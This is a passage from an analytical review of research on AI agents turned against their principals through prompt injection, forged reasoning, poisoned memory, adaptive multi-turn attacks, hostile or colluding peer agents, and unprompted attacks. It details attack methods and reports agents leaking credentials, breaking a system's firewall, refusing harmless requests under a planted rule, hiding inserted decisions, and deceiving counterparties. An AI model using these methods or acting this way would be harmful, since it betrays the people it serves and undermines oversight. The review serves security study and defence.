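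Their scheme also reserves the term "collusion" for situations where we do not want the agents to cooperate. The buyer and the seller both want a deal, so their agents are supposed to cooperate to some extent. *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "boundary problem" in separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and a sale at a bad price is a borderline case.

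The term "collusion" fits better when an agent's job is to be independent. Suppose the buyer uses a second agent to approve purchases, and that agent knowingly helps the purchasing agent get a forbidden order through. If the purchasing agent fools the approving agent instead, this is another case of deception rather than collusion. Several proposals for making AI safe rely on one system checking another, and they fail if the two work together.

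The intrusion into Hugging Face, as Anderson describes it, is closer to real collusion. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but they shared methods of attack through a hidden message board, and one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. These agents had the same principal and influenced one another to act against its wishes. Anderson thinks, though, that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If so, the other agents may have encouraged it without having to turn it against OpenAI.

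## Does the turned agent still pursue its principal's goal?

A turned agent may be an accomplice, which knows that it is working against its principal, or a dupe, which does not. This difference does not affect whether the case counts as a security failure, which requires only an adversary and an effect that nobody authorised. Nor does it affect whether the agent counts as misaligned under the behavioural definition of alignment. Under the intent definition, however, a turned agent is misaligned only if its aim has changed.

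Suppose the seller's agent sends a message and the buyer's agent orders the premium product at 120. There are three possible explanations:

- False belief: the agent still wants what the buyer wants, but has the facts wrong. It may believe, for example, that a new law requires the premium features.
- Mistaken source: the agent still wants to serve the buyer, but takes the seller's text for the buyer's order.
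- New goal: the agent now aims at something else, such as carrying out the message or earning money for the seller.

Each explanation predicts something different when the buyer investigates.

| | The buyer deletes the message | The buyer labels its true source | The buyer asks whether the order serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The agent stops, unless it has noted the false claim | Little changes, unless the agent distrusts the seller | "Yes", citing the false claim |
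| Mistaken source | The agent stops, unless it has noted the order as the buyer's | The agent stops | "Yes", citing the buyer's order |
| New goal | The agent carries on, as long as its own plans remain | Nothing changes | "No", or a lie |

An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so whatever the message changed must be in the text the model reads next, including its own reasoning and notes. If the buyer deletes all of that text along with the message, the agent returns to normal whichever explanation is right, so the test can't distinguish between the explanations. It is more useful to delete only the message and then check whether the agent wrote down a claim, an order or an aim.

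### Text that sounds like the principal

Developers tag each part of the text that a language model reads to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far models rely on these tags. They put identical web text inside different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal state which tag surrounded the text. Because the wording was the same in every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

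When text written by real users was tagged as tool output, the probe still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user across four open models, and never more than a 20% probability of coming from a tool. The style of the text affected the models' perception of its source more than the tag did.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether this affected an agent's behaviour. The agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. The researchers framed the same command in 212 ways, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. They ran 1,000 attempts and ranked them by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of the lowest-ranked group and 70% of the highest.

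This is the best evidence that models follow planted commands because they mistake the source. It is not conclusive, because a framing that sounds like the user may also persuade in other ways. However, the link held even among framings that declared the same role. The models had at most 120 billion parameters, and the commands came from web pages, not from another agent in conversation.

Newer models seem to pay more attention to where text comes from. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 728 combinations of task and attack built on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Each agent received the same attack through different channels. Against Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded in 2.2% of cases when a tool returned it, 35.7% when it came with the answer to a question the agent had asked its user, and 84.5% when it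 was in the user's request. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never obeyed an attack from a tool, but it complied in 65% to 97% of cases, depending on the type of task, when the attack was in the user's request.

If the words of a message could give an agent a new goal, the channel should have mattered much less than it did. Agents that deal with each other also ask each other questions. In the licence sale, the buyer's agent might ask the seller's agent which version supports its software, and the seller's agent could attach a command to its answer. But the agents in the experiment asked their own user, so they had more reason to trust the reply.

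Sehwag and colleagues also had language models judge why agents had complied. "Confused" agents mistook the planted instruction for part of the user's task. "Persuaded" agents showed signs of recognising the instruction as external or odd, but followed it because it seemed authoritative or necessary. Both were common when the attack came with an answer to the agent's question. Sehwag and colleagues report agreement between judges only on whether an agent complied, so the reasons are less certain than the success rates.

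Many of these agents did both the user's task and the attacker's. This is only weak evidence that the attack had not replaced the user's goal, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would also want the user's task to get done.

### Forged thoughts

When an agent mistakes an attacker's text for its own thinking, it is harder to tell whether the agent has adopted a new goal or only misjudged where an instruction came from. Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, to the command hidden on the web page. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, which obeyed it 26% of the time. Adding the reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

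In a related test on harmful chat requests, the quality of the forged argument hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the stylistic markers of the model's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently weren't evaluating the argument, so false belief is a poor explanation here.

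Ye and colleagues call this a failure of perception, and the model does mistake the source of the text. But it also accepts a decision in that text as its own. A clerk can check a forged invoice against what the employer wants, but an agent that finds "I have decided to send the file" among what it takes to be its own thoughts has less to check it against. This is the closest that planted text comes to replacing an agent's assignment, and it weakens the comparison between a turned agent and a deceived employee.

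### Agents that notice and comply

An agent may obey an outsider's order knowing where it came from, rather than because it mistook the source. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes on eight open models to detect, before the model wrote anything, whether the latest tool result contained an injection. On types of attack and task that were not in the training data, the probes scored 0.93 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

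The researchers then examined 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected an injection shown to Qwen3-8B, a small model. They had GPT-5.4 read the agent's reasoning and action in each turn.

| What the agent did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a risk, but did not act on it | 298 | 47.0% |
| Never considered the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

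The 47.0% is weaker support for calling these agents misaligned than it looks, because "recognised" includes reasoning that only mentions untrusted content or a conflict with the original task. An agent might notice such a conflict and still conclude that its user had changed the request. The turns also came from two of the hardest combinations of task and attack. The two largest models in the study, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, obeyed injections in only 0.4% and 1.5% of the runs in which they encountered one.

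Detecting information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a customer-service agent and attacked them with messages such as orders to ignore previous instructions. In the model they studied most closely, a probe could detect the attack at every layer. They then replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the average state from runs that had resisted. In all five models, this changed little in the first third of the layers but reversed compliance in 77% to 92% of cases in the last third.

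However, those attacks came from the user. When Wen and colleagues moved the instructions into retrieved documents, the replacement worked in 43.3% of cases, and random noise of the same size worked equally often. Their result explains how a model can detect an attack without resisting it, but so far it provides little evidence about agents turned by outside text.

An agent may also decide differently each time it reads the same injection. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent read an injection, then let it continue several times. Qwen3-8B gave mixed results, complying in some runs and resisting in others, in 7% of situations without written reasoning and 28% with it. In the banking tasks with mixed results, most runs that complied had discussed the injection, but so had nearly half of those that resisted.

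In one of these runs, the agent treated the planted text as a note from its user. It wavered between the user's task and the attacker's, then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. Jia and colleagues suggest that such an agent is weighing two requests that seem to come from the same principal. This explanation fits another result, though they did not test the cause: reasoning made the outcome much less predictable when the attack posed as the user than when it openly announced an override. Reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32%, but raised it from 62% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

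An agent that obeys in one run and refuses in the next hardly has a settled new goal. The effect of reminders supports this. Dong and colleagues attached a safety reminder to every tool result, the closest these experiments came to labelling the true source in plain words. In another test, whenever the probe detected an injection, they inserted a few sentences at the start of the agent's reasoning to remind it that the tool content was untrusted and that it must not carry out tasks found there. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

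| Model | No defence | Reminder with tool results | Inserted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the models except the smallest obeyed fewer attacks when given a reminder, which suggests that they had not changed sides, since an agent that had would have little reason to heed it. But the reminder arrived with the attack, so it may have stopped agents from turning and yet be unable to bring back one that had already turned. It also told the agent to be careful, which a label alone would not do.

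A few failures remained even with the inserted reasoning. One agent had to recommend a French restaurant in Paris. After the inserted sentences, it restated the user's request and chose a restaurant that met it, but emailed the recommendation to an address the user had never mentioned. None of the three explanations fits this well. The agent had the right facts and stated the right goal, and the inserted sentences included a warning about the source, but its action did not follow from any of this.

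### False facts and false requirements

When a message contains a lie but no command, the natural explanation for an agent turning against its principal is that it believed the lie. The agent's behavior in Anthropic's experiment with lying informants, for example, can be explained without a change of goal. That experiment also resembles a conversation between agents more than most injection tests do, although the informants followed a script.

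An attacker can also lie to an agent about what its task requires. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a planted instruction presented as a check to complete before starting work. The agent reasoned that it needed to verify some cloud credentials before it could change the code. It copied the credentials into a file that the project would share, then returned to the user's task. It apparently leaked the credentials in order to do its job. In another run, the agent identified the planted text as an injection and continued with its original task.

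Changing the stakes, for example by raising the price, could help distinguish an agent with a false belief about what the buyer needs from one that is mistaken about who gave its instructions. If the seller's agent has convinced the buyer's agent that the law requires the premium features, the buyer's agent should still compare suppliers and refuse an absurd price. If the buyer's agent instead thinks the buyer ordered the purchase, it might pay whatever the order specifies.

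### Behaviour that persists through memory

Turned behaviour clearly outlasts the message only when the attack changes the agent's memory. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injections, separates attacks that aim to change what an agent retains for future tasks from other attacks.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) gives a simple formula for how an agent's memory changes:

*M*ⱼ₊₁ = *F*(*M*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ)

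*M*ⱼ is the agent's memory before session *j*, *C*ⱼ is the record of that session, and *F* is the agent's usual procedure for updating its memory. Text from a hostile web page read in session *j* can therefore reach the next session through the agent's memory, but the formula doesn't change the model itself.

Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that the agent has a new goal. The notes usually present the instruction as the principal's own. The attack in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) is worded as a user's request to remember a "requirement", so that the agent will save it as a preference. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) considers add-ons that write to the instruction files some agents read when they start. The agent can't tell the user's entries from the add-on's, and the planted entry remains after the user removes the add-on.

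In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a made-up rule in the memory of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In later sessions, the agent cited the rule when it refused harmless requests. An agent with a new goal would not need to cite a rule, so this one seems to have treated the rule as one of its instructions, though a case study cannot show how often that happens.

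According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Patlan and colleagues found that AI agents can be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct injections, because agents treat a past entry as established context.

All this suggests that attacks through memory work because the agent mistakes the source of a note, or because it forms a false belief if the note contains only a claim. The SAFE-Mem results are consistent with that. Li and colleagues enforced limits based on a claim's source, and with GPT-4o-mini, for example, the success rate of attacks fell from 49.8% to 6.2%. But their system withholds a claim from the model when its source lacks the authority that a request needs, so the results show that tracking sources makes the attacks less successful, not that a model would heed a label giving the source if it saw one.

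Agents can also drift from their task without an attacker. Deng and colleagues asked OpenClaw for a basic security check, and it went on to change the firewall and restart services until nobody could reach the system. If investigators had found a hostile message in the log, they might easily have blamed the message for the agent's drift.

### Asking the agent

If the buyer's agent admits that the order does not serve the buyer, it probably wasn't acting on a false belief or a mistake about where its instructions came from. If it says the order does serve the buyer, the buyer learns very little, because a fooled agent would say so sincerely and an agent with a new goal might lie.

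Models also do not always report what influenced them. In an experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning that presented leaving Abraham Lincoln off a list as the model's own decision, not the user's request. The model continued in the first person, repeated that the decision was its own, and concealed it from the user in its answer. A seller's agent cannot write directly into another model's reasoning, but forged thoughts on a web page might have a similar effect.

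Attackers can also try to make the agent reassure its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which part of the scoring rewarded attacks that got the agent to run a destructive command and present it to the user as helpful maintenance. An agent turned this way might give the buyer a false reason because the message told it to, or because it believed the reason.

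Reading the agent's spontaneous remarks has similar limits. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested whether models reviewing code still carried out an instruction they described as suspicious. Its measure counts any cautious wording, even if the model has not identified an attack, and misses attacks the model detects but does not mention.

A record that contains only a message, a purchase and an assurance therefore fits all three explanations. Repeated trials help, because the buyer can change the channel, the price or the wording and see what makes a difference. But as Ye and colleagues point out, a model that obeys text regardless of its tag may have misread the tag, or read it correctly and ignored it. Telling these apart requires access to the model's internal state, which a customer of a commercial agent normally doesn't have.

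### Loyal agents in a turned team

In Triedman and colleagues' control-flow experiments, teams of agents ran an attacker's program although every agent was working for the user. In one Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the attacker's file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely instead. It created and read a dummy file, then realised that this was not what the user wanted. To give the user the right file, it went back to the attacker's file and ran it, which carried out the attack.

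Every agent in such a team can be loyal to the principal even if the team as a whole is not. The orchestrator mistakes the attacker's demand for another agent's error report, so it has a false belief about how to open the file. The agent that runs the code is following the orchestrator's order, as it should. Triedman and colleagues conclude that the root cause is not a lack of safety alignment in the individual agents.

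The user, however, gave the task to the team. By the behavioural definition of alignment, the team was misaligned, because it did not do what the user preferred. The intent definition is harder to apply, because it's unclear what a team is trying to do. A written plan that directs all the members might count as the team's goal. AutoGen's Magentic-One keeps such a plan in a task ledger outside the individual agents. If the attacker's step entered that plan, we could say the team adopted it even though no member changed its aim. But the attack worked at least as well on AutoGen's Selector, which has no ledger. For Selector, describing the team's goal adds little to describing what each agent passed to the others.

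The same question applies to a single agent, because the buyer uses a model together with its notes, tools and instructions. Suppose the seller's agent has planted a false purchasing policy in those notes. If the notes are part of the agent, the agent now has an aim that the buyer never gave it. If the agent only reads the notes, its aim is unchanged and it is following a forged policy. Experiments on the model cannot settle which description is right, because both predict the same behavior.

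## Does an attacking agent differ from hostile text?

The message that turned the buyer's agent against the buyer could have come from the seller's agent or from a person who typed it into a product page. If the source makes no difference, the case is ordinary prompt injection or manipulation through another channel, which the security view already covers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's scope rule would exclude it, because a single AI system could pose the same risk.

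The conflict view therefore holds only if an attacking agent can do something that a poisoned web page can't. An agent might adapt its attack to the victim's replies over many turns, benefit from the trust that agents give one another, or choose to attack when nobody told it to.

A strict test of whether an attacking agent gains by adapting to replies would use two copies of the buyer's agent. One would negotiate with a live seller's agent, while the other would receive recorded messages that worked in an earlier negotiation, in the same order whatever it replied. If the recorded messages worked as well as the live agent, adapting did not make the attack more effective. The published comparisons are less strict.

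### Attacks that adapt over several turns

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single planted message with an attack spread over several steps. The single message told the agent to put the attacker's task before the user's. For the longer attack, a planner model broke the attacker's task into small actions and linked them to the user's task with plausible steps in between. Suppose the user wants an event added to a calendar and the attacker wants an email sent. The attacker might first plant text telling the agent to search the inbox, so that sending an email seems a natural next step. A second model wrote these texts over up to five turns, revising them based on the agent's responses.

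| Model under attack | Single message | Attack over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-3 | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 80% |
| Qwen-3 | 82% | 93% |

The best evidence for a difference comes from GPT-5.1, on which the single message almost never worked but the longer attack worked about one time in five. However, the single message was a standard template from an older benchmark, so the two attacks differed in wording and planning as well as in adaptation.

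Further tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3 partly separated these factors. Success rose steeply when Jiang and colleagues allowed more turns, but only moderately when they allowed more rounds of revision. Taking more turns depends less on having an agent, since a patient person could plant a series of pages without revising any of them. The separation was only partial because each extra turn also gave the attacker more feedback.

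The attacking models in this comparison wrote text that the victim found in web pages, emails and tool results, and never spoke to it as fellow agents. The experiment therefore suggests only that an agent can write better hostile text.

### A seller's agent in conversation

In *ConVerse*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the licence sale. A user's assistant planned a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package by talking to a service provider's agent. The provider's agent sold from a catalogue and presented its attacks as plausible requests during the conversation. In one case, the user wanted a home with an office and a workshop, and the provider's agent offered a house at CAD 825,000, near the top of the budget. It also added premium management and luxury travel services, which it described as suitable for "tech professionals".

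Upselling of this kind succeeded against GPT-5 in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of purchase. Gomaa and colleagues also tried to get assistants to cancel appointments or send harmful emails. For the models they tested on all three types of task, these attacks and the upselling together succeeded 33% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 60% for GPT-5.

This shows that an agent can successfully attack an assistant through conversation, but not that the attack needed a conversation to succeed, because no assistant read the same requests in a fixed document. The attacks were also only partly adaptive. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the requests and their justifications in advance, and the researchers corrected them. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, explains that the provider's agent timed its requests to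 the progress of the task and dropped an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resisted.

Attempts to extract private information succeeded more often, 64% of the time on average. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most of the other attacks, leaked the information in 73% of cases. Conversation does seem to matter here, because another agent can get the secret in an ordinary reply, whereas text on a web page usually has to get the agent to upload or email it somewhere. In one case, the assistant needed to say only that its user wanted room for family visits, and the provider's agent pressed for details such as who visited and how often. But an online form with a box for "further details" can collect the same information, so anything that can receive an answer may have this advantage.

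Bansal and colleagues also put agents on both sides of a market, but the fake credentials and injections were in business descriptions that did not change during the negotiation. Their results on manipulation therefore mainly concern hostile text, even though an agent represented each seller.

In the same market, buyers' agents also strongly preferred the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every manipulation tactic, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A seller's agent could exploit this by answering quickly, without lying or planting a command. This requires a live seller rather than a static page, but not an AI agent, because a simple script can also reply quickly.

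### Repeated steering

A conversation also lets an attacker persist. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified New York in which 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 "Red" agents, whose identity was hidden, tried to talk them into passing billboards. All the agents started from Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the researchers retrained both sides over ten rounds.

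Blue agents rejected more than 90% of bad suggestions on receiving them, yet in every round at least 70.7% of Blue agents ended up at a billboard. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues reviewed 1,500 journeys. After contact with one Red agent, 56.6% of Blue agents were diverted, compared with 94.8% after several contacts. Of those that initially rejected a malicious suggestion, 84.6% later gave in or drifted to a billboard.

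The rise from 56.6% to 94.8% is weaker evidence for persistence than it appears. Sinha and colleagues describe the analysis as heuristic and did it after the fact. They did not randomly assign Blue agents to meet one Red agent or several. A Blue agent that was already lost would travel further, meet more Red agents and pass more billboards, even if nothing the Red agents said had any effect. The main measure adds to this problem because it counts any visit to a billboard, whatever the reason. Three language models that judged how far agents had resisted manipulation also agreed poorly with one another.

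The simulation still suggests that short tests can overstate an agent's resistance. A test that stopped after the first bad suggestion would have rated these agents as over 90% resistant.

### A hostile agent inside a team

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) compared an attacking agent with fixed text more directly in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five teams of agents, for work such as planning travel and writing code, and 238 harmful actions for an attacker to bring about. In one condition, they told a member of the team to keep playing its normal role while manipulating the others. In the other two, they used a fixed order to ignore all previous instructions, placed either in the user's request or in a tool's output.

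| Model | Hostile agent | Fixed order in user's request | Fixed order in tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| Mistral | 59% | 58% | 38% |
| Command-R | 49% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 71% | 60% | 59% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 41% | 38% |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that agents manipulate much more effectively than static attacks do. The table supports this for four of the six models but shows almost no gap for Mistral and Qwen3. In the personal-assistant team, Qwen3 carried out 73.5% of the harmful actions when the order came from a tool and only 20.4% when a hostile agent asked.

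The scoring also favours the hostile agent. Each member of the team took a turn as the attacker, and an action counted as achieved if any of them succeeded. The order injected into the user's request apparently had no such extra chances. It was also very crude, and a better-written one might have closed much of the gap.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a different ranking. It tested ten models in teams of four agents, with 300 attacks in fields such as finance and healthcare. The most successful attacks were fixed sentences added to the user's request. For example, claiming that the request came from somebody in authority worked up to 82% of the time, averaged across models.

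It is fairer to compare a hostile agent with a poisoned tool result than with an edited user request, because an attacker who can edit the request already has the user's authority. The table gives average success rates across the ten models in three AutoGen arrangements. A saboteur is a single agent that produces wrong or useless output, and colluding agents work together towards a harmful action.

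| Arrangement | Command in tool output | Saboteur | Colluding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, led by an orchestrator | 27% | 44% | 4% |
| Round Robin, fixed order | 56% | 47% | 13% |
| Swarm, agents choose who goes next | 52% | 47% | 3% |

The saboteur did better than the planted command under an orchestrator and worse in the other two arrangements, so how the team was arranged mattered at least as much as whether the attacker was an agent. The comparison is rough because success meant something different for each attack. A saboteur can ruin a task without turning another agent. Collusion scored low partly because in some runs one colluding agent did its part and the other failed.

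In both benchmarks, the hostile agent was on the victim's own team. The seller's agent in the licence sale is an outsider, so the buyer's agent has less reason to believe it.

### Trust between peer agents

If agents obey one another more readily than they obey documents, an attacking agent has an advantage even if it never adapts. The most quoted evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models would install malicious software when the request came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document.

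| Source of the request | Models that ran the software |
|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused to run the software when the instruction came from a document, and Llama 4 refused when it came from either a document or the user. All three ran it when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues infer that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

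The percentages are shares of models, not of attempts. A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked once in up to 18 tries (six wordings, each run up to three times), so the percentages don't show how often each model resisted.

A more serious problem is that the requests differed in more than their source. The user's prompt and the document added pressure to the command, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew. The other agent passed on only the command, which looks less like an attack. The agent that received it also had a different job, which was only to carry out the other agent's instructions. To isolate the effect of trust in peers, a person would have to send the same bare command to an agent with the same job.

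However, a smaller test in the same work showed that models don't obey everything another agent sends. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool that could only check a network address, and hid a malicious command after the address. The attack worked when the command came from the user or a document. When it came from another agent, all three models picked out the address and ignored the rest. The attack through another agent worked again when the models had a more powerful tool for searching files.

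Models also trust some documents more than others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical instructions in different parts of an agent's environment. GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. People put instructions in to-do files, so the model had some reason to take them more seriously there. Models may trust messages from peer agents for a similar reason, which would make trust in peers one example of a general habit of trusting sources where they expect instructions.

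Guo and colleagues also found that even advanced models could not reliably pick the best place for an injection, although an attacker trained to do so did better. An agent does not automatically know whom or what its victim trusts. Even the trained attacker still produces hostile text, in the form of a fixed instruction in a well-chosen file.

Hostile text can also exploit trust between agents if it first reaches an agent that passes it on. The attack in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment began this way, and the false error reports in Triedman and colleagues' tests reached the agent that ran code in the same way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that such attacks spread without the attacker having access to the channels between agents. It describes an experiment in which one hostile image, given to one agent, eventually compromised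 more than a million others, though none of the agents involved needed to have a harmful goal.

Most of this evidence also concerns agents within one system. In session smuggling, a financial assistant trusted a research assistant that an attacker controlled. This suggests that the problem can extend to agents outside the system, but the attack was reported without a success rate. The newest target in these comparisons is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, so they don't show how models from late 2026 treat other agents.

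### Attacks that nobody ordered

In all these benchmarks, researchers either told an agent to attack or arranged for hostile text to reach one, so the results cannot show whether an agent would choose to attack on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report gives an early example of an unprompted attack, in which an old, specially trained model attacked another model in 4% of cases.

Later cases are stronger evidence that agents will choose to attack, but weaker evidence that they will choose to turn one another against their principals. The copies of Claude that sabotaged each other's programs had no orders to, but they mostly attacked accounts and files rather than trying to turn each other. The sellers' agents in *Toolflation* are closer to the licence sale, because they addressed their inflated descriptions to buyers' agents. But the exaggeration built up over many rounds of rewriting,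 so it is hard to say that any agent decided to deceive.

This difference concerns where an attack comes from, not how well it works. Whoever wrote a poisoned page normally intended the harm, so a buyer can partly protect itself by dealing only with honest companies. That protection is weaker if an honest company's agent may attack without being told to.

Suppose 5% of sellers are dishonest and always sell the premium product at 120, while the rest sell the licence at 60. The buyer's expected gain is 40 − 60 × 0.05 = 37. If the agents of honest sellers also sell the premium product in 4% of cases, without being told to, the chance that the buyer ends up with it rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 8.8%, and the expected gain falls to about 34.7. The 4% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate for agents in real trade.

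### When the seller did not want the attack

An attack that nobody ordered may be a failure of the attacking agent as well as of the agent it attacked. In the licence sale, suppose the seller hopes to keep the buyer for five years. At a price of 60 a year, the seller earns 20 a year, or 100 in total. If its agent instead lies to get 95 and the buyer finds out, the seller earns 55 once and loses the customer, which leaves it 45 worse off.

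The seller's agent is misaligned by the behavioural definition of alignment. Whether it is misaligned by the intent definition depends on what it was trying to do. If it thought a high price this year was what the seller wanted, it made a mistake. If it knew that the seller had forbidden lying and lied anyway, it is misaligned by both definitions. The buyer's agent may have tried faithfully to serve the buyer and believed a lie. If so, the misalignment in this case is between the seller's agent and the seller.

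The seller's wishes are often hard to establish. A seller that tells its agent only to get the best price has neither told it to lie nor forbidden it to, and may be happy with the result until a customer complains.

The case for the conflict label is also strongest when the attack is unwanted. Both companies would have preferred five honest sales at 60, worth 200 to the buyer and 100 to the seller, to the single sale at 95, which leaves the buyer with 5 and the seller with 55. The single sale is therefore off the Pareto frontier and counts as conflict by the Foundation's definition, unlike the one-off lie. That would be true even if a short-sighted seller had ordered the lie behind it. But because the seller did not order it, the companies' wishes don't explain the attack, so the conflict is between the agents and not, as one objection to the label held, between the companies.

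The security label still applies, because the buyer's agent did something that nobody on the seller's side had authority to make it do. The only difference is that the adversary may be the seller's agent rather than the seller.

Of the three proposed differences, adaptation has the firmest evidence. Attacks over several steps beat a standard single message on most of the models tested, but this does not show that a live agent beats a well-planned series of fixed texts. Special trust in peers is plausible, but the experiments have not separated its effect from those of wording and role, and hostile text can also exploit that trust when a peer passes it on. Agents sometimes attack without orders, which a web page cannot do, but it is still a guess that they will often turn other companies' agents against their principals this way. For an attack that somebody ordered, little is therefore lost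 by taking the security view and treating the attacking agent as a skilled and persistent source of hostile text. The security view has a real gap only when nobody ordered the attack, because the fault may then be in the attacking agent itself.

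## What the label changes in testing and defence

A company that fears a seller could turn its purchasing agent against it will want to test the agent first, and the test it chooses will depend on what it thinks the problem is. If it sees a security problem, it will probably have a red team attack the agent and count how often the attacks work. If it sees misalignment, it will check whether the agent stays loyal under pressure. If it sees conflict, it will let the agent trade with sellers' agents and score the results for every company involved.

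### Three tests of one purchase

These tests can give different results for the same agent. The table applies them to the licence sale, assuming that the seller would accept 60. The red team counts bad purchases. The loyalty test covers what the agent decides and what it reveals. The welfare test adds up the two companies' payoffs, which can total at most 60.

| What the buyer's agent does | Red team | Loyalty test | Total welfare |
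|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a lie and buys the licence at 60 | Pass | Pass | 60, pass |
| Believes the lie and pays 95 | Fail | Fail | 60, pass |
| Obeys a forged order for the premium product | Fail | Fail | 10, fail |
| Reveals that the buyer would pay up to 100, but still pays 60 | Pass | Fail | 60, pass |
| Ignores every message from a seller and buys nothing | Pass | Fail | 0, fail |

The two companies' payoffs add up to 60 at either price, so an agent that believed the lie still gets a full score on the welfare test. An evaluator can partly fix this by reporting each company's payoff as well as the total, but a low payoff may only mean that the buyer's agent haggled badly.

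A low total can also hide an attack, because failed deals can produce the same total. Suppose the two agents' total averages 50 over many sales. That could happen if one sale in six ended without a deal (60 × 5/6 = 50), or if a forged order got the buyer's agent to buy the premium product in one sale in five (60 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 50). An evaluator looking for failures to cooperate might train both agents to bargain better, which would not stop the forged orders.

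An agent that refuses all contact with other agents looks perfectly secure if the red team counts only successful attacks. Some real defences come close to this. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DataSentinel, a detector that stops the task when it finds an injection in the user's request. With DataSentinel in place, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded less than 4% of the time, but the agent also completed less than 4% of users' tasks during those attacks. Another detector, which screened outside content, cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85% to 40% when nobody was attacking. The paper therefore reports the agent's usefulness, with and without attacks, alongside the attack success rate.

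### Where system cards report prompt injection

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers prompt injection under "Agentic safety", next to tests of whether people can misuse agents for things like influence campaigns. It has separate chapters on cyber capabilities, safeguards and alignment, none of which includes prompt injection. The November card for version 5.2 keeps this arrangement, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

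Even so, the alignment results in the September card include Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This matters for turned agents because a forged order from head office is one such claim.

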